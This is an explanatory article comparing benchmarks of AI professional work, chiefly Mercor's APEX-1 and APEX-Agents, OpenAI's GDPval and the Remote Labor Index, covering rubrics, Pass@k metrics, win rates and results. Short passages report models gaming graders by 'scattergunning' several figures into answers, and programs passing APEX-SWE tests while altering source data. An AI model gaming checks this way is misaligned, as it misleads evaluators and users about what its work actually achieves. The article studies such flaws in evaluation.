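# Mercor's APEX-Agents compared with earlier benchmarks of professional work

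## What these benchmarks measure and how they score

APEX-Agents is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, for AI systems that do office work. The company Mercor released it in January 2026. The AI has to carry out tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law in a simulated workplace with files, mail and spreadsheets. APEX-Agents is one of several recent benchmarks designed to measure AI on work that people get paid for, while many older benchmarks resemble exams.

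Mercor's earlier test, the AI Productivity Index (APEX-1), gives the model everything it needs in one message. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 led that test in late November 2025 with 67.0%. Two months later, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best system passed only 24.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks, which require it to find the material itself. By late November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed top scores of 81.1% on APEX-1 and 84.2% on APEX-Agents.

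The 67.0% score includes credit for partly correct answers, while the 24.0% score counts only tasks that the system got entirely right. With partial credit, the system that scored 24.0% scores 39.5%, so the scoring rule alone accounts for about 15 of the 43 points between the two scores. Having to look for information may well explain part of the remaining gap. Ten months of progress may well explain part of the later rise to 84.2%, but that score comes from a version of APEX-Agents that Mercor revised in September 2026, with half as many tasks and a new grader.

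Mercor is not a neutral party, because its customers are largely the companies whose models it ranks. It runs a marketplace for expert labour, paying lawyers, bankers, engineers and other specialists to write tasks, grade answers and produce training material, and it sells the results to AI developers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, puts the network at more than five million experts and the company's valuation at $20 billion. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that about 91% of Mercor's $614 million gross revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the same article. Hornstein, in *Venture’s AI Fever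 Goes Nuclear*, pointed to the risk for Mercor if one of them moved to a rival.

The catalogue in Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* includes 2,620 training tasks under the name APEX Agents, more than five times as many as the benchmark had at launch. A low score on the benchmark is therefore a reason to buy Mercor's data, and a rising score is evidence that such data works. Outsiders can check Mercor's results because it published the 480 original tasks, the answer keys and the software for running them, though developers can also train on those tasks. Mercor's commercial interest doesn't make the scores wrong, but a result someone else has reproduced deserves more weight than one that only Mercor has reported.

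### Single-turn and agentic tasks

Suppose a manager wants to know how much the team overspent its travel budget in the second quarter. In a single-turn test, the model receives the question with three documents: the budget, the list of expenses, and a note from the finance department that conference fees no longer count as travel. It then returns one answer.

In an agentic test, the model receives the question and access to the company's files. It opens the shared drive, finds two versions of the budget, works out which is current, and opens the expense list. If it searches the mail, it also finds the finance note. Then it does the sum. The arithmetic is the same as in the non-agentic version, but the model now works in a loop, in which it calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step. A model running in such a loop is called an "agent". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for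 AI agents* warns that mistakes in a loop can spread and compound. If the agent picks the old budget, every later step that relies on it will be wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct.

A "single-turn" task can still allow tools, because the term describes what the model receives at the start. APEX-1 has no tools. Mercor converts the source files to text and appends them to the prompt, and Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents*, call it the "tool-free" member of the family. OpenAI's GDPval, a test built on work products from 44 occupations, also supplies the full context of each task up front, but Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, switched on web search and a code interpreter for the OpenAI models they tested. In *Benchmarking methodology*, Mercor lists its own runs of the GDPval tasks as "multi-step agentic", so the label depends as much on how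 someone runs a task as on the task itself.

APEX-Agents also begins with a single prompt. Under its standing instructions, the agent cannot ask for help or clarification, and Mercor turned web search off to keep results reproducible. If there are two versions of a budget, the agent has to work out from the files which one to use, where a junior analyst would ask somebody. Some benchmarks do allow questions. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer service, a language model played the customer, and the agent had to draw out the details of the request in conversation. Between APEX-1 and APEX-Agents, Mercor instead moved the inputs from the prompt into a workspace and gave the model tools to reach them.

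Those tools come from the harness, the software around the model. A harness gives the model a list of tools, carries out its calls, shortens the conversation when it grows too long, and ends the run. The one that Vidgen and colleagues used allowed 250 steps per task and counted any longer run as a failure. It summarised the earlier conversation when that reached 70% of the text the model can take in at once, and the agent could finish only by submitting a final answer. All of these choices can change a score, which is why Anthropic treats an agent test's result as a measurement of the model and harness together.

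Two APEX-Agents scores may therefore not be comparable even when the tasks are identical. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of how agents do with different kinds of tools, runs APEX-Agents tasks in its own harness and leaves each model's reasoning effort at the provider's default. Mercor's public leaderboard uses the maximum effort, so the study cautions against comparing its absolute scores with the leaderboard's. Mercor (2026) similarly warns that, for the revised benchmark, even a different version of the same harness may produce results that don't match the published ones.

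### Rubrics and the scores that come out of them

Mercor grades both of its benchmarks with rubrics. A rubric is a checklist that an expert writes for one task. Each item, called a criterion, is a short statement that is either true or false of the answer. One criterion from a published APEX-1 banking example requires a net annual return of 29.79% but accepts anything between 29.49% and 30.09%.

A second language model, the judge model, grades the answers, since eight systems with eight attempts each at 480 tasks produce about 125,000 individual grades, too many for experts to assign. In the launch version of APEX-Agents, the judge model received the task, the agent's answer, a log of the agent's changes to files, and one criterion at a time, and it returned "met" or "not met". It did not receive the steps the agent took, so it graded only the finished work product, or deliverable, and an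 agent that reached the right figure by luck scored the same as one that had read the right email.

Checklists of this kind can reward answers that list several figures, because a criterion is met if the right figure appears in the answer, and an answer with three figures may well contain it. Mercor found in July 2026 that models were gaining marks this way, which it calls "scattergunning", and replaced the judge as a result (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*).

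The travel budget example can also show how marks become scores. Suppose the right answer is that the team spent $48,200 against a budget of $42,000. The rubric has four criteria, and an agent makes four attempts.

| Criterion | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out conference fees | met | met | met | not met |
| Gives travel spending as $48,200 | met | met | met | not met |
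| Gives the overspend as $6,200 | met | met | met | not met |
| Names the June sales flights as the main cause | met | not met | met | met |
| Share of criteria met | 100% | 75% | 100% | 25% |

The mean score is the average share of criteria met, here 75%. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt meets every criterion, here 50% because two of the four attempts did. The second attempt got every number right and left out only one sentence about the cause, but under Pass@1 it counts as a failure, the same as the fourth attempt, which never found the finance note.

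Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k of them do. With all four attempts in play, this agent has a Pass@4 of 100% and a Pass^4 of 0%. When k is smaller than the number of attempts on record, Yao and colleagues, who introduced Pass^k, count combinations. If an agent passes c attempts out of n, then for that task

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

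Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are six ways to pick two of the four attempts. One of the six consists of the two failures, so Pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. One consists of the two passes, so Pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. The benchmark's score is the average of these figures over all tasks.

The same four answers score 0%, 17%, 50%, 75%, 83% or 100%, depending on how they are scored. Real results also vary with the metric, though less widely. In one set of 3,840 runs, Gemini 3 Flash, the Google model that led APEX-Agents at launch, had a Pass^8 of 13.4%, a Pass@1 of 24.0%, a Pass@8 of 36.7% and a mean score of 39.5%.

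The most relevant metric depends on the job. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run automatic tests on eight attempts and keep one that works. A banker with eight different valuations is not much better off than with one, because there is no answer key to show which is right. For that sort of work, Pass@1 and Pass^k are closer to what a client would notice, and the mean score is mostly useful for seeing how close failed attempts came to passing.

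### Why all-or-nothing scoring is harsher

Pass@1 gets stricter as the rubric gets longer. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. Its mean score is 80% however long the rubric is. But its chance of passing a four-criterion task is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%, and its chance of passing a fifteen-criterion task is 0.8 to the fifteenth, or about 4%. These lengths are close to the benchmarks' averages. APEX-Agents averaged 4.06 criteria per task at launch, and APEX-1 averages 14.81. A model that scores 67.0% on APEX-1 might therefore meet every criterion on very few of its tasks.

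The calculation is only an illustration, because real criteria are correlated. In the travel example, the fourth attempt failed three criteria because the agent didn't read one note. This correlation makes perfect answers more common than the multiplication suggests, as do differences in difficulty between tasks. If an agent always met either all of a task's criteria or none, Pass@1 would equal the mean score.

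In the APEX-Agents launch results, Gemini 3 Flash met criteria at an average rate of 39.5% and passed 24.0% of the tasks. If it had met each criterion independently at that rate, it would have passed between 10% and 13%, given that 92 of the 480 tasks have a single criterion and 79 have two. It met no criteria in 40.3% of its runs.

The two November 2026 figures do not use the same measure either. APEX-1 still reports a mean score. The 84.2% on APEX-Agents is unlabeled, but it is almost certainly a Pass@1, because Mercor's *APEX newsletter* shows the same leaderboard with Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6%, and Bennett and colleagues report 68.6% as that model's Pass@1. A pass counts as 100% under both measures, but a failure counts as zero in Pass@1 and can earn partial credit in a mean score. The same APEX-Agents runs would therefore score the same or higher under APEX-1's more lenient measure.

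For part of 2026, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* named the mean score as the main ranking measure. APEX-Agents percentages from different months may therefore not be comparable, and an undated one could be either a mean score or the main measure used at other times.

### Win rates

GDPval's headline figure is a win rate based on professionals' rankings, not a rubric. Patwardhan and colleagues gave professionals from the relevant occupation a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and asked them to rank the deliverables. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the AI deliverable ranks above the human expert's.

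GDPval's win rate depends heavily on whether ties are included. If graders prefer the AI version in 30 comparisons out of 100, call 20 a draw and prefer the human version in 50, the win rate is 30% counting only wins and 50% counting wins and ties. The best-known GDPval result, 47.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, counts both.

A win rate compares deliverables with each other rather than with a fixed standard, so it can reach 50% even when both are poor. It also reflects layout and style, which a list of required figures leaves out. A 50% win rate therefore can't be compared directly with a 50% Pass@1. Some GDPval percentages are mean scores rather than win rates. The 88.3% at the top of Mercor's own GDPval board, for example, is the mean score a judge model gave on 213 of the 220 public tasks.

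### The main benchmarks by date

- June 2024: τ-bench, from the company Sierra. An agent handles 165 retail and airline requests in conversation with a simulated customer and passes or fails each one.
- September 2025: APEX-v1.0, the first version of APEX-1. It has 200 single-turn tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine, with rubrics.
- October 2025: GDPval, from OpenAI. Experts compare AI and human deliverables blind on 220 public tasks out of 1,320.
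- Late 2025: APEX-v1-extended, the enlarged APEX-1. It has 400 tasks with shorter rubrics and reports a mean score.
- January 2026: APEX-Agents 1.0. It has 480 tasks in 33 simulated workplaces, and its leading measure is Pass@1.
- May 2026: Harvey LAB, from the legal AI company Harvey. Agents draft memos, contracts and filings for 1,749 legal tasks, with Pass@1 as the measure.
- September 2026: APEX-Agents 1.1. It has 240 tasks with clearer specifications and a judge that gives no credit for scattergunned answers.

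## Single-turn tests marked against a checklist: APEX-1

APEX-1 has 400 tasks, 100 for each of four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm, and primary care doctor. Mercor keeps the tasks secret so that AI developers can't train on them. Each task has a request, source documents, and a rubric.

According to Bencheck and colleagues, 137 experts worked on the tasks, averaging more than seven years in their industries. Candidates had an interview and then a paid trial in which they wrote sample prompts and rubrics. Those who passed based their tasks on their own daily work. A reviewer had to approve each request before the expert could write the rubric, which was then also reviewed. Bencheck and colleagues estimate that a professional would need 2.7 hours for the average task, with a range from half an hour to 20 hours.

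The source documents for a task can be up to 100,000 tokens long, or roughly 75,000 English words. Experts either found free public documents or wrote their own, so the tasks contain nothing from the paid databases that bankers and lawyers use. In every prompt, Mercor also instructs the model not to ask follow-up questions and says it can assume that the prompt contains every file it needs, so the model never has to work out whether something is missing.

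### From APEX-v1.0 to APEX-v1-extended

*Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) explains that Mercor doubled the number of tasks in late 2025 to make its comparisons between models more consistent. Mercor changed the rubrics and the grading at the same time.

| | APEX-v1.0 | APEX-v1-extended |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 400 |
| Experts | 76 | 137 |
| Criteria per task | 29.09 | 14.81 |
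| Source documents per task | 5.83 | 3.70 |
| Judge | Panel of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Score on a task | Median of three runs | Mean of eight runs |
| GPT-5's overall score | 64.2% | 67.0% |

The rubrics became shorter partly because the new tasks have fewer criteria and partly because Mercor removed "excess" criteria from the old tasks. A consulting example that Mercor published with APEX-v1.0 suggests a possible reason for the removals. The client needs a forecast of how many plastic bottles the world will use each year from 2024 to 2030. The rubric has 32 criteria, and 28 of them are yearly figures from four seven-year series. The prompt requires the model to round the population growth rate to 0.90% before using it. A model that used the unrounded rate would get slightly different figures for population, bottles and tonnage in every year, and could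 fail 21 criteria because of that one error.

Moving to a single judge could introduce bias, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the ten models in the November 2025 results and so graded its own answers and those of two other Google models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.8 and 3.1 points lower on the new version than on APEX-v1.0, which is some evidence against favouritism. The judge's task is also narrow, since it assesses one criterion at a time. It doesn't receive the source documents, so it can't check the answer against them.

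Four other models were tested on both versions. GPT-5 gained 2.8 points, OpenAI's o3 gained 3.6, xAI's Grok 4 gained 2.2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 lost 3.9. Changes in the tasks, rubrics and grading therefore moved scores by up to four points in either direction, so a gap of that size between two models scored on different versions is not good evidence that one is better.

### A worked example from private equity

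Task 1588, one of those Mercor has made public, concerns a leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a company partly with borrowed money and aim to sell it at a profit some years later. The investment firm TPG is considering buying a European wholesaler of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The model receives only the spreadsheet that TPG's team has built for the deal. It has to raise yearly payroll growth from 5% to 7% and work out the results of two possible sales, one in the 2028 financial year for 15 times the company's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) and one a year later for 16 times.

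For each scenario, the model must calculate five figures: the investors' annual return, the multiple of their money they get back, TPG's performance fee (its "carry"), the share of the gain from higher earnings, and the share from a higher price relative to earnings.

The prompt spells out how to divide the money. The answer key implies that the investors put in about $45.1 million, and that their stake is worth about $149 million at the 2028 sale. The division then goes as follows:

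1. The investors get back their $45.1 million.
2. They also get 8% a year on it, compounded over four years, which comes to $16.2 million.
3. Of the $87.7 million that is left, 5% goes to the company's managers, or $4.4 million.
4. TPG takes 20% of the rest as carry, or $16.7 million, and the investors get the other $66.7 million.

The investors end up with $128.0 million, which is 2.84 times what they put in, or a return of 29.8% a year over four years.

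The division is easy, but first the model has to work out how the higher payroll changes profits in every year up to the sale, and how much debt remains at the end. In this respect, the test is harder than the job, where an analyst would change a cell in the spreadsheet and let Excel recalculate the rest. The model has only the text of the spreadsheet and no tools, so it must redo the affected rows itself.

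The rubric has ten criteria, one per figure, each with a tolerance of about ±1%. An answer earns nothing for a sound method, for comparing the two scenarios or for advising TPG on whether to go ahead. The criteria also overlap a good deal. The annual return follows from the multiple and the number of years, so a model that gets the multiple right will nearly always get the annual return right too. A mistake in the payroll calculation could make all ten figures wrong.

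Much of an analyst's work is already done when the task begins. Somebody has obtained management's projections, built the spreadsheet, decided that the payroll forecast was too optimistic and chosen the two scenarios. The prompt also defines who counts as an investor and specifies how many decimals to give. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026), a study independent of Mercor, points out that a benchmark makes choices for the model when it supplies a curated set of documents, which settles what evidence to use, or prescribes a format, which settles how to present the result.

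The instructions are this detailed because, if the prompt left the order of payments open, several different answers would be defensible, and a rubric with one set of figures would fail some competent work. But the more the prompt specifies, the more the task depends on careful calculation and the less it requires judgement about the deal.

### Results in November 2025

Bencheck and colleagues tested ten models at the end of November 2025, using the highest reasoning setting where a model offered a choice. The last column gives each model's overall score on 100 separate tasks that Mercor made public.

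| Model | Overall | Banking | Consulting | Law | Medicine | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 61.3% | 63.1% | 77.9% | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.3% | 63.0% | 64.0% | 68.5% | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| Grok 4 | 63.5% | 59.6% | 59.8% | 70.2% | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| o3 | 63.5% | 57.7% | 59.0% | 75.5% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.1% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 74.0% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
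| GPT-5.1 | 59.4% | 44.3% | 51.9% | 77.4% | 64.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4% | 54.1% | 58.9% | 68.5% | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3% | 51.1% | 55.6% | 68.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 72.4% | 59.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.4% | 42.0% | 49.4% | 61.8% | 52.1% | 43.8% |

All ten models did best in law, and all except Gemini 3 Pro did worst in banking. On average, they scored 71.5% in law and 53.4% in banking. The rubrics may reward different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models are better at law than at banking. In a law example from APEX-v1.0, the model writes a memo advising a musician's widower on whether he owns the copyright in the musician's albums. Many of the 22 criteria are plain statements of copyright law, such as that a notice ending the record company's rights must be in writing. A memo could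 meet several of these and still reach the wrong conclusion. By contrast, an early mistake in Task 1588 loses almost all the points.

GPT-5.1 came out after GPT-5 but scored 7.6 points lower. Foody and colleagues found this unsurprising, because OpenAI had mainly aimed to make the newer model more conversational. Scores fell by 17.0 points in banking and 11.2 in consulting, but only 1.5 in medicine and 0.5 in law. This pattern is consistent with GPT-5.1 doing less of the long calculation that the banking and consulting examples require.

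Bencheck and colleagues compared every pair of models task by task to see which differences were more than chance. Pairing the scores stops a hard task from counting against only one of the two models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and with the usual 5% threshold about two pairs would look different by luck, so the team used a stricter threshold of about 0.1%. Of the 45 differences, 35 passed.

Bencheck and colleagues also measured how far each model stood above or below the ten-model average on each task, in standard deviations. GPT-5 has a clearer lead on this scale, scoring 0.50 against 0.28 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 moves up from fifth place to second, and they conclude that it is particularly strong on the hardest tasks. I don't think that follows, because the scale gives extra weight to tasks on which the models score close together, and those tasks can be very easy as well as very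 hard.

Variation between runs has little effect on the overall score. A model's score on a single task varied by about 9 points from run to run, but over 400 tasks and eight runs that variation should average out to about 0.2 points. Mercor has since cut the runs per task to four, which should reduce precision only slightly. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test. In November 2026, Mercor reported the leading score as 81.1%, plus or minus 2.0 points.

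### The 100 public tasks

The public tasks, 25 for each job, came from the same group of experts, and anyone may use them for testing or training. They are the only part of APEX-1 that outsiders can rerun with Mercor's grading software, so nobody outside Mercor can repeat the test that produced GPT-5's 67.0%.

Nine of the ten models scored lower on the public tasks, and the average drop across all ten was 6 points, although these tasks look easier, with an average of 11.40 criteria and 1.79 documents. Bencheck and colleagues describe the public set as "slightly more challenging", which is fair for the top four models, whose scores moved by 2.3 points or less. But GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each lost more than 10 points. The ranking hardly changed, but the gaps between models' scores did. GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.5, for example, grew from 3.9 points to 11.0.

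Models may have scored lower on the fresh public tasks than on the secret test because the public tasks involve more calculation. The four models whose scores fell least also have the four highest banking scores. This explanation remains a guess, because Bencheck and colleagues don't break down the public results by job. A leak of the secret test into the models' training could also explain the gap, but that is unlikely here, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop and was already on the market when Mercor first published APEX-1.

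### What the scores leave out

A high APEX-1 score is good evidence that a model can read professional documents, apply specialist knowledge to them and reason its way to the expected findings, but much weaker evidence that it could do the job. Foody and colleagues describe real workplace information as messy, incomplete and scattered across documents and chat threads, whereas in APEX-1 an expert has already collected it. The model also doesn't have to operate any software or produce a working spreadsheet that a colleague could open and change.

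The tasks also cover each job unevenly. The corporate lawyers among Mercor's experts said they spend 30% of their time drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts, but Mercor's report on APEX-v1.0 lists marking up contracts among the work the test didn't substantially cover. The medical tasks leaned towards emergency cases, although the job is primary care. The experts who wrote the tasks and those who reviewed them also disagreed most about medicine, so the medical rubrics may be less reliable than the others.

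Even on the work the tasks cover, a score reflects only what the rubric checks. The APEX-v1.0 rubrics did not deduct marks for false or irrelevant claims, so an answer could score highly despite containing invented claims. Mercor's own reviews found no systematic sign of this. Mercor also worried that models might gain marks by writing at great length, but length explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. This does not rule out hedging, since a short answer can also give several alternative figures, as Mercor (2026) later found models doing on APEX-Agents.

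Hua and colleagues found a more serious gap in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark that Mercor made with the company Cognition. In 13 of the 25 public tasks they examined, a program could alter the source data and still pass every test. Their finding shows how much a set of specific checks can miss, though they didn't examine APEX-1, whose rubrics work differently.

Because the score is a mean, it also doesn't show how many tasks GPT-5 got entirely right, which would matter to an employer. Mercor warns in its report on APEX-v1.0 that an answer that scores 60% might be "effectively useless".

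The same report acknowledged that supplying the sources makes the test easier. It predicted that scores would fall if models had to find the right information themselves, and it proposed building shared "data rooms", each with the files for several tasks. Mercor did this four months later with the simulated workplaces of APEX-Agents.

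## AI work judged against human work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people compare each AI deliverable with one that a professional made for the same job. This shows an employer more directly than a checklist score does whether a model's work is as good as a professional's. In February 2026, the best AI system matched or beat the professional in 74% of comparisons on GDPval, but on only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

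### How OpenAI chose the GDPval tasks

GDPval is named after gross domestic product. To choose its tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, such as manufacturing, finance and health care. In each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total pay, provided the work was mostly digital. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to label every task listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks.

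Each sector has five occupations except retail, which has four, making 44 in total. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes software developers, lawyers and nurses, but also concierges, private detectives and supervisors of police officers. Each occupation has 30 tasks, so concierges count as much towards the score as software developers, whatever their shares of GDP. OpenAI published five tasks from each occupation, or 220 of the 1,320.

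Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks, basing them on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task then went through about five reviews, in which another professional in the same occupation checked that it was realistic and that someone else could do it with the files provided.

A task has a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable that the expert produced. In one public example, the model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. It receives one document listing the steps for booking the club's guest houses and another with screenshots, and has to turn them into a branded PDF guide for the rest of the team. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, describes another task, which asks for a price quotation from a medical equipment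 manufacturer. The model gets a price list but has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web.

### Grading without labels

The experts who ranked the unlabelled deliverables for the 220 public tasks spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model.

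Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the content unchanged, so graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Graders who picked winners at random would agree 50% of the time. The verdict on a single task therefore depends a good deal on who grades it, though much of that noise averages out over hundreds of comparisons.

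OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five points below the experts' agreement with each other. However, the grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, and they still recommend human experts for grading.

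### The first results and the reasons for losing

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in September 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the human experts. It did especially well on layout and visual polish. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, which here means following instructions carefully and getting calculations right.

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the graders' written explanations to find out why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to provide files they had promised, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as the stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs.

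A deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be usable, so OpenAI asked other experts to rate a set of GPT-5's losing deliverables by how serious their failures were. They rated a little under half "acceptable but subpar", the most common rating. About 29% were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In the remaining 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version to the human's. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so these ratings imply that at most about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and at most about 2% were catastrophic.

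Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. In government, retail and wholesale, the strongest models came close to the experts, but in some other sectors every model did poorly.

### OpenAI's later scores

Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties) and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had reached 71% (50% wins and 21% ties). GPT-5.2 Pro's lead is three points if ties count and ten points if only wins do.

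Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these scores, all of which count ties:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The order of the top few models may well be due to chance. If OpenAI still used the 220 public tasks, with one verdict per task, a score near 85% would have a margin of error of about five points either way. Repeated attempts and several graders would narrow that margin, but Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI hasn't said how many graders it has used since the original paper.

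The April 2026 scores appear to be the latest that OpenAI has published. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, highlights other tests of computer use and professional work. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that the announcement had no GDPval score. With scores already near 85%, OpenAI may have felt that there was little left to measure. In February, Brand and Burnham had found that GDPval was closer than APEX-Agents or the Remote Labor Index to saturation, the point at which the best models have almost no room left to improve.

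The rise from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months probably reflects mostly better models, but other factors may have contributed. The tasks have been public since September 2025. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether training could raise its GDPval score, and reports that it did. The released models may not have had such training, which might also make a model better at office work in general. Some tasks have also become easier with time. Brand and Burnham say about 5% assume a date that is now in the past, such as a request for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened. The dated tasks could explain a few points of the rise at most.

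### How much time a model saves

OpenAI reported that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. Those figures include only the model's running time and OpenAI's charges for it. Someone still has to check the result and redo the work if it isn't good enough.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the saving with these steps included. They assumed that a professional tries the model once, reviews the output, and does the whole task by hand if the output falls short. The expected time per task is then

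M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's running time, R is the time for review, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the task takes a professional without AI. They define w as the share of comparisons that the model wins outright, without ties.

For GPT-5, H is 404 minutes, R is 109 minutes and w is 39.0%. The model ran about 90 times faster than the professional, so M is about 4.5 minutes. The calculation goes as follows:

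1. Running the model and reviewing its output takes 4.5 + 109 = 113.5 minutes.
2. The professional has to redo the task 61% of the time, which adds 0.61 × 404 = 246 minutes on average.
3. The total is about 360 minutes, compared with 404 without the model.

The professional is therefore about 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it, and saves 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. For GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of its comparisons, the same calculation gives 0.87, so trying it first would have slowed the professional down. A model has to win about 28% of its comparisons to save as much time as reviewing its work takes.

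Even if the model always won (w = 100%), a professional would still need to check its work. The total would be 113.5 minutes, making the professional about 3.6 times as fast. An instantaneous model would raise this only to 404/109, or 3.7. Any further time savings would have to come from shorter reviews.

Later models have already moved much of the way to this limit. Replacing GPT-5's win rate with GPT-5.5's 84.9%, while counting ties as good enough to use and keeping the other numbers unchanged, gives a speedup of about 2.3 times.

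The result depends on rough inputs that may make the model look less useful than it is. Experts estimated the hours themselves, and the paper isn't consistent about the average. A table of task statistics gives 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise GPT-5's figure from 1.12 to about 1.24. The formula also leaves out the time someone would spend reviewing a colleague's work, and it assumes that the professional discards every losing deliverable and starts again, although the severity ratings suggest that nearly half of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable.

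Two other simplifications favour the model. The formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and it assumes that the reviewer can always tell which deliverables are good enough. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so some bad work would probably pass review.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It mostly uses projects that freelancers had already completed (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025), whereas OpenAI had experts write tasks based on their own work.

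The Remote Labor Index started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. It excluded work that involves physical labour, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excluded projects that require talking with the client or a team. Evaluators had to be able to inspect everything in a web browser, so the benchmark leaves out back-end programming and favours work that people can see or hear.

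The team recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. It collected 550 projects this way and rejected many in review. The final 240 include about 30 that the team found elsewhere online and used with permission. The team has published 10 of the 240 projects and keeps the other 230 private.

The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633. A few very large projects pull these averages up, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200. Brand and Burnham summarise three of the public projects:

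- Make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, working from photographs.
- Arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a specified list of instruments.
- Render several interior designs for an apartment, given its floor plans and photographs.

The agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators compare its deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects it completes to this standard.

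Mazeika and colleagues considered rubrics but found that they often weren't enough, because a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure is weak evidence that evaluators can recognise the few deliverables that deserve to pass, because almost every deliverable failed when the benchmark launched. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

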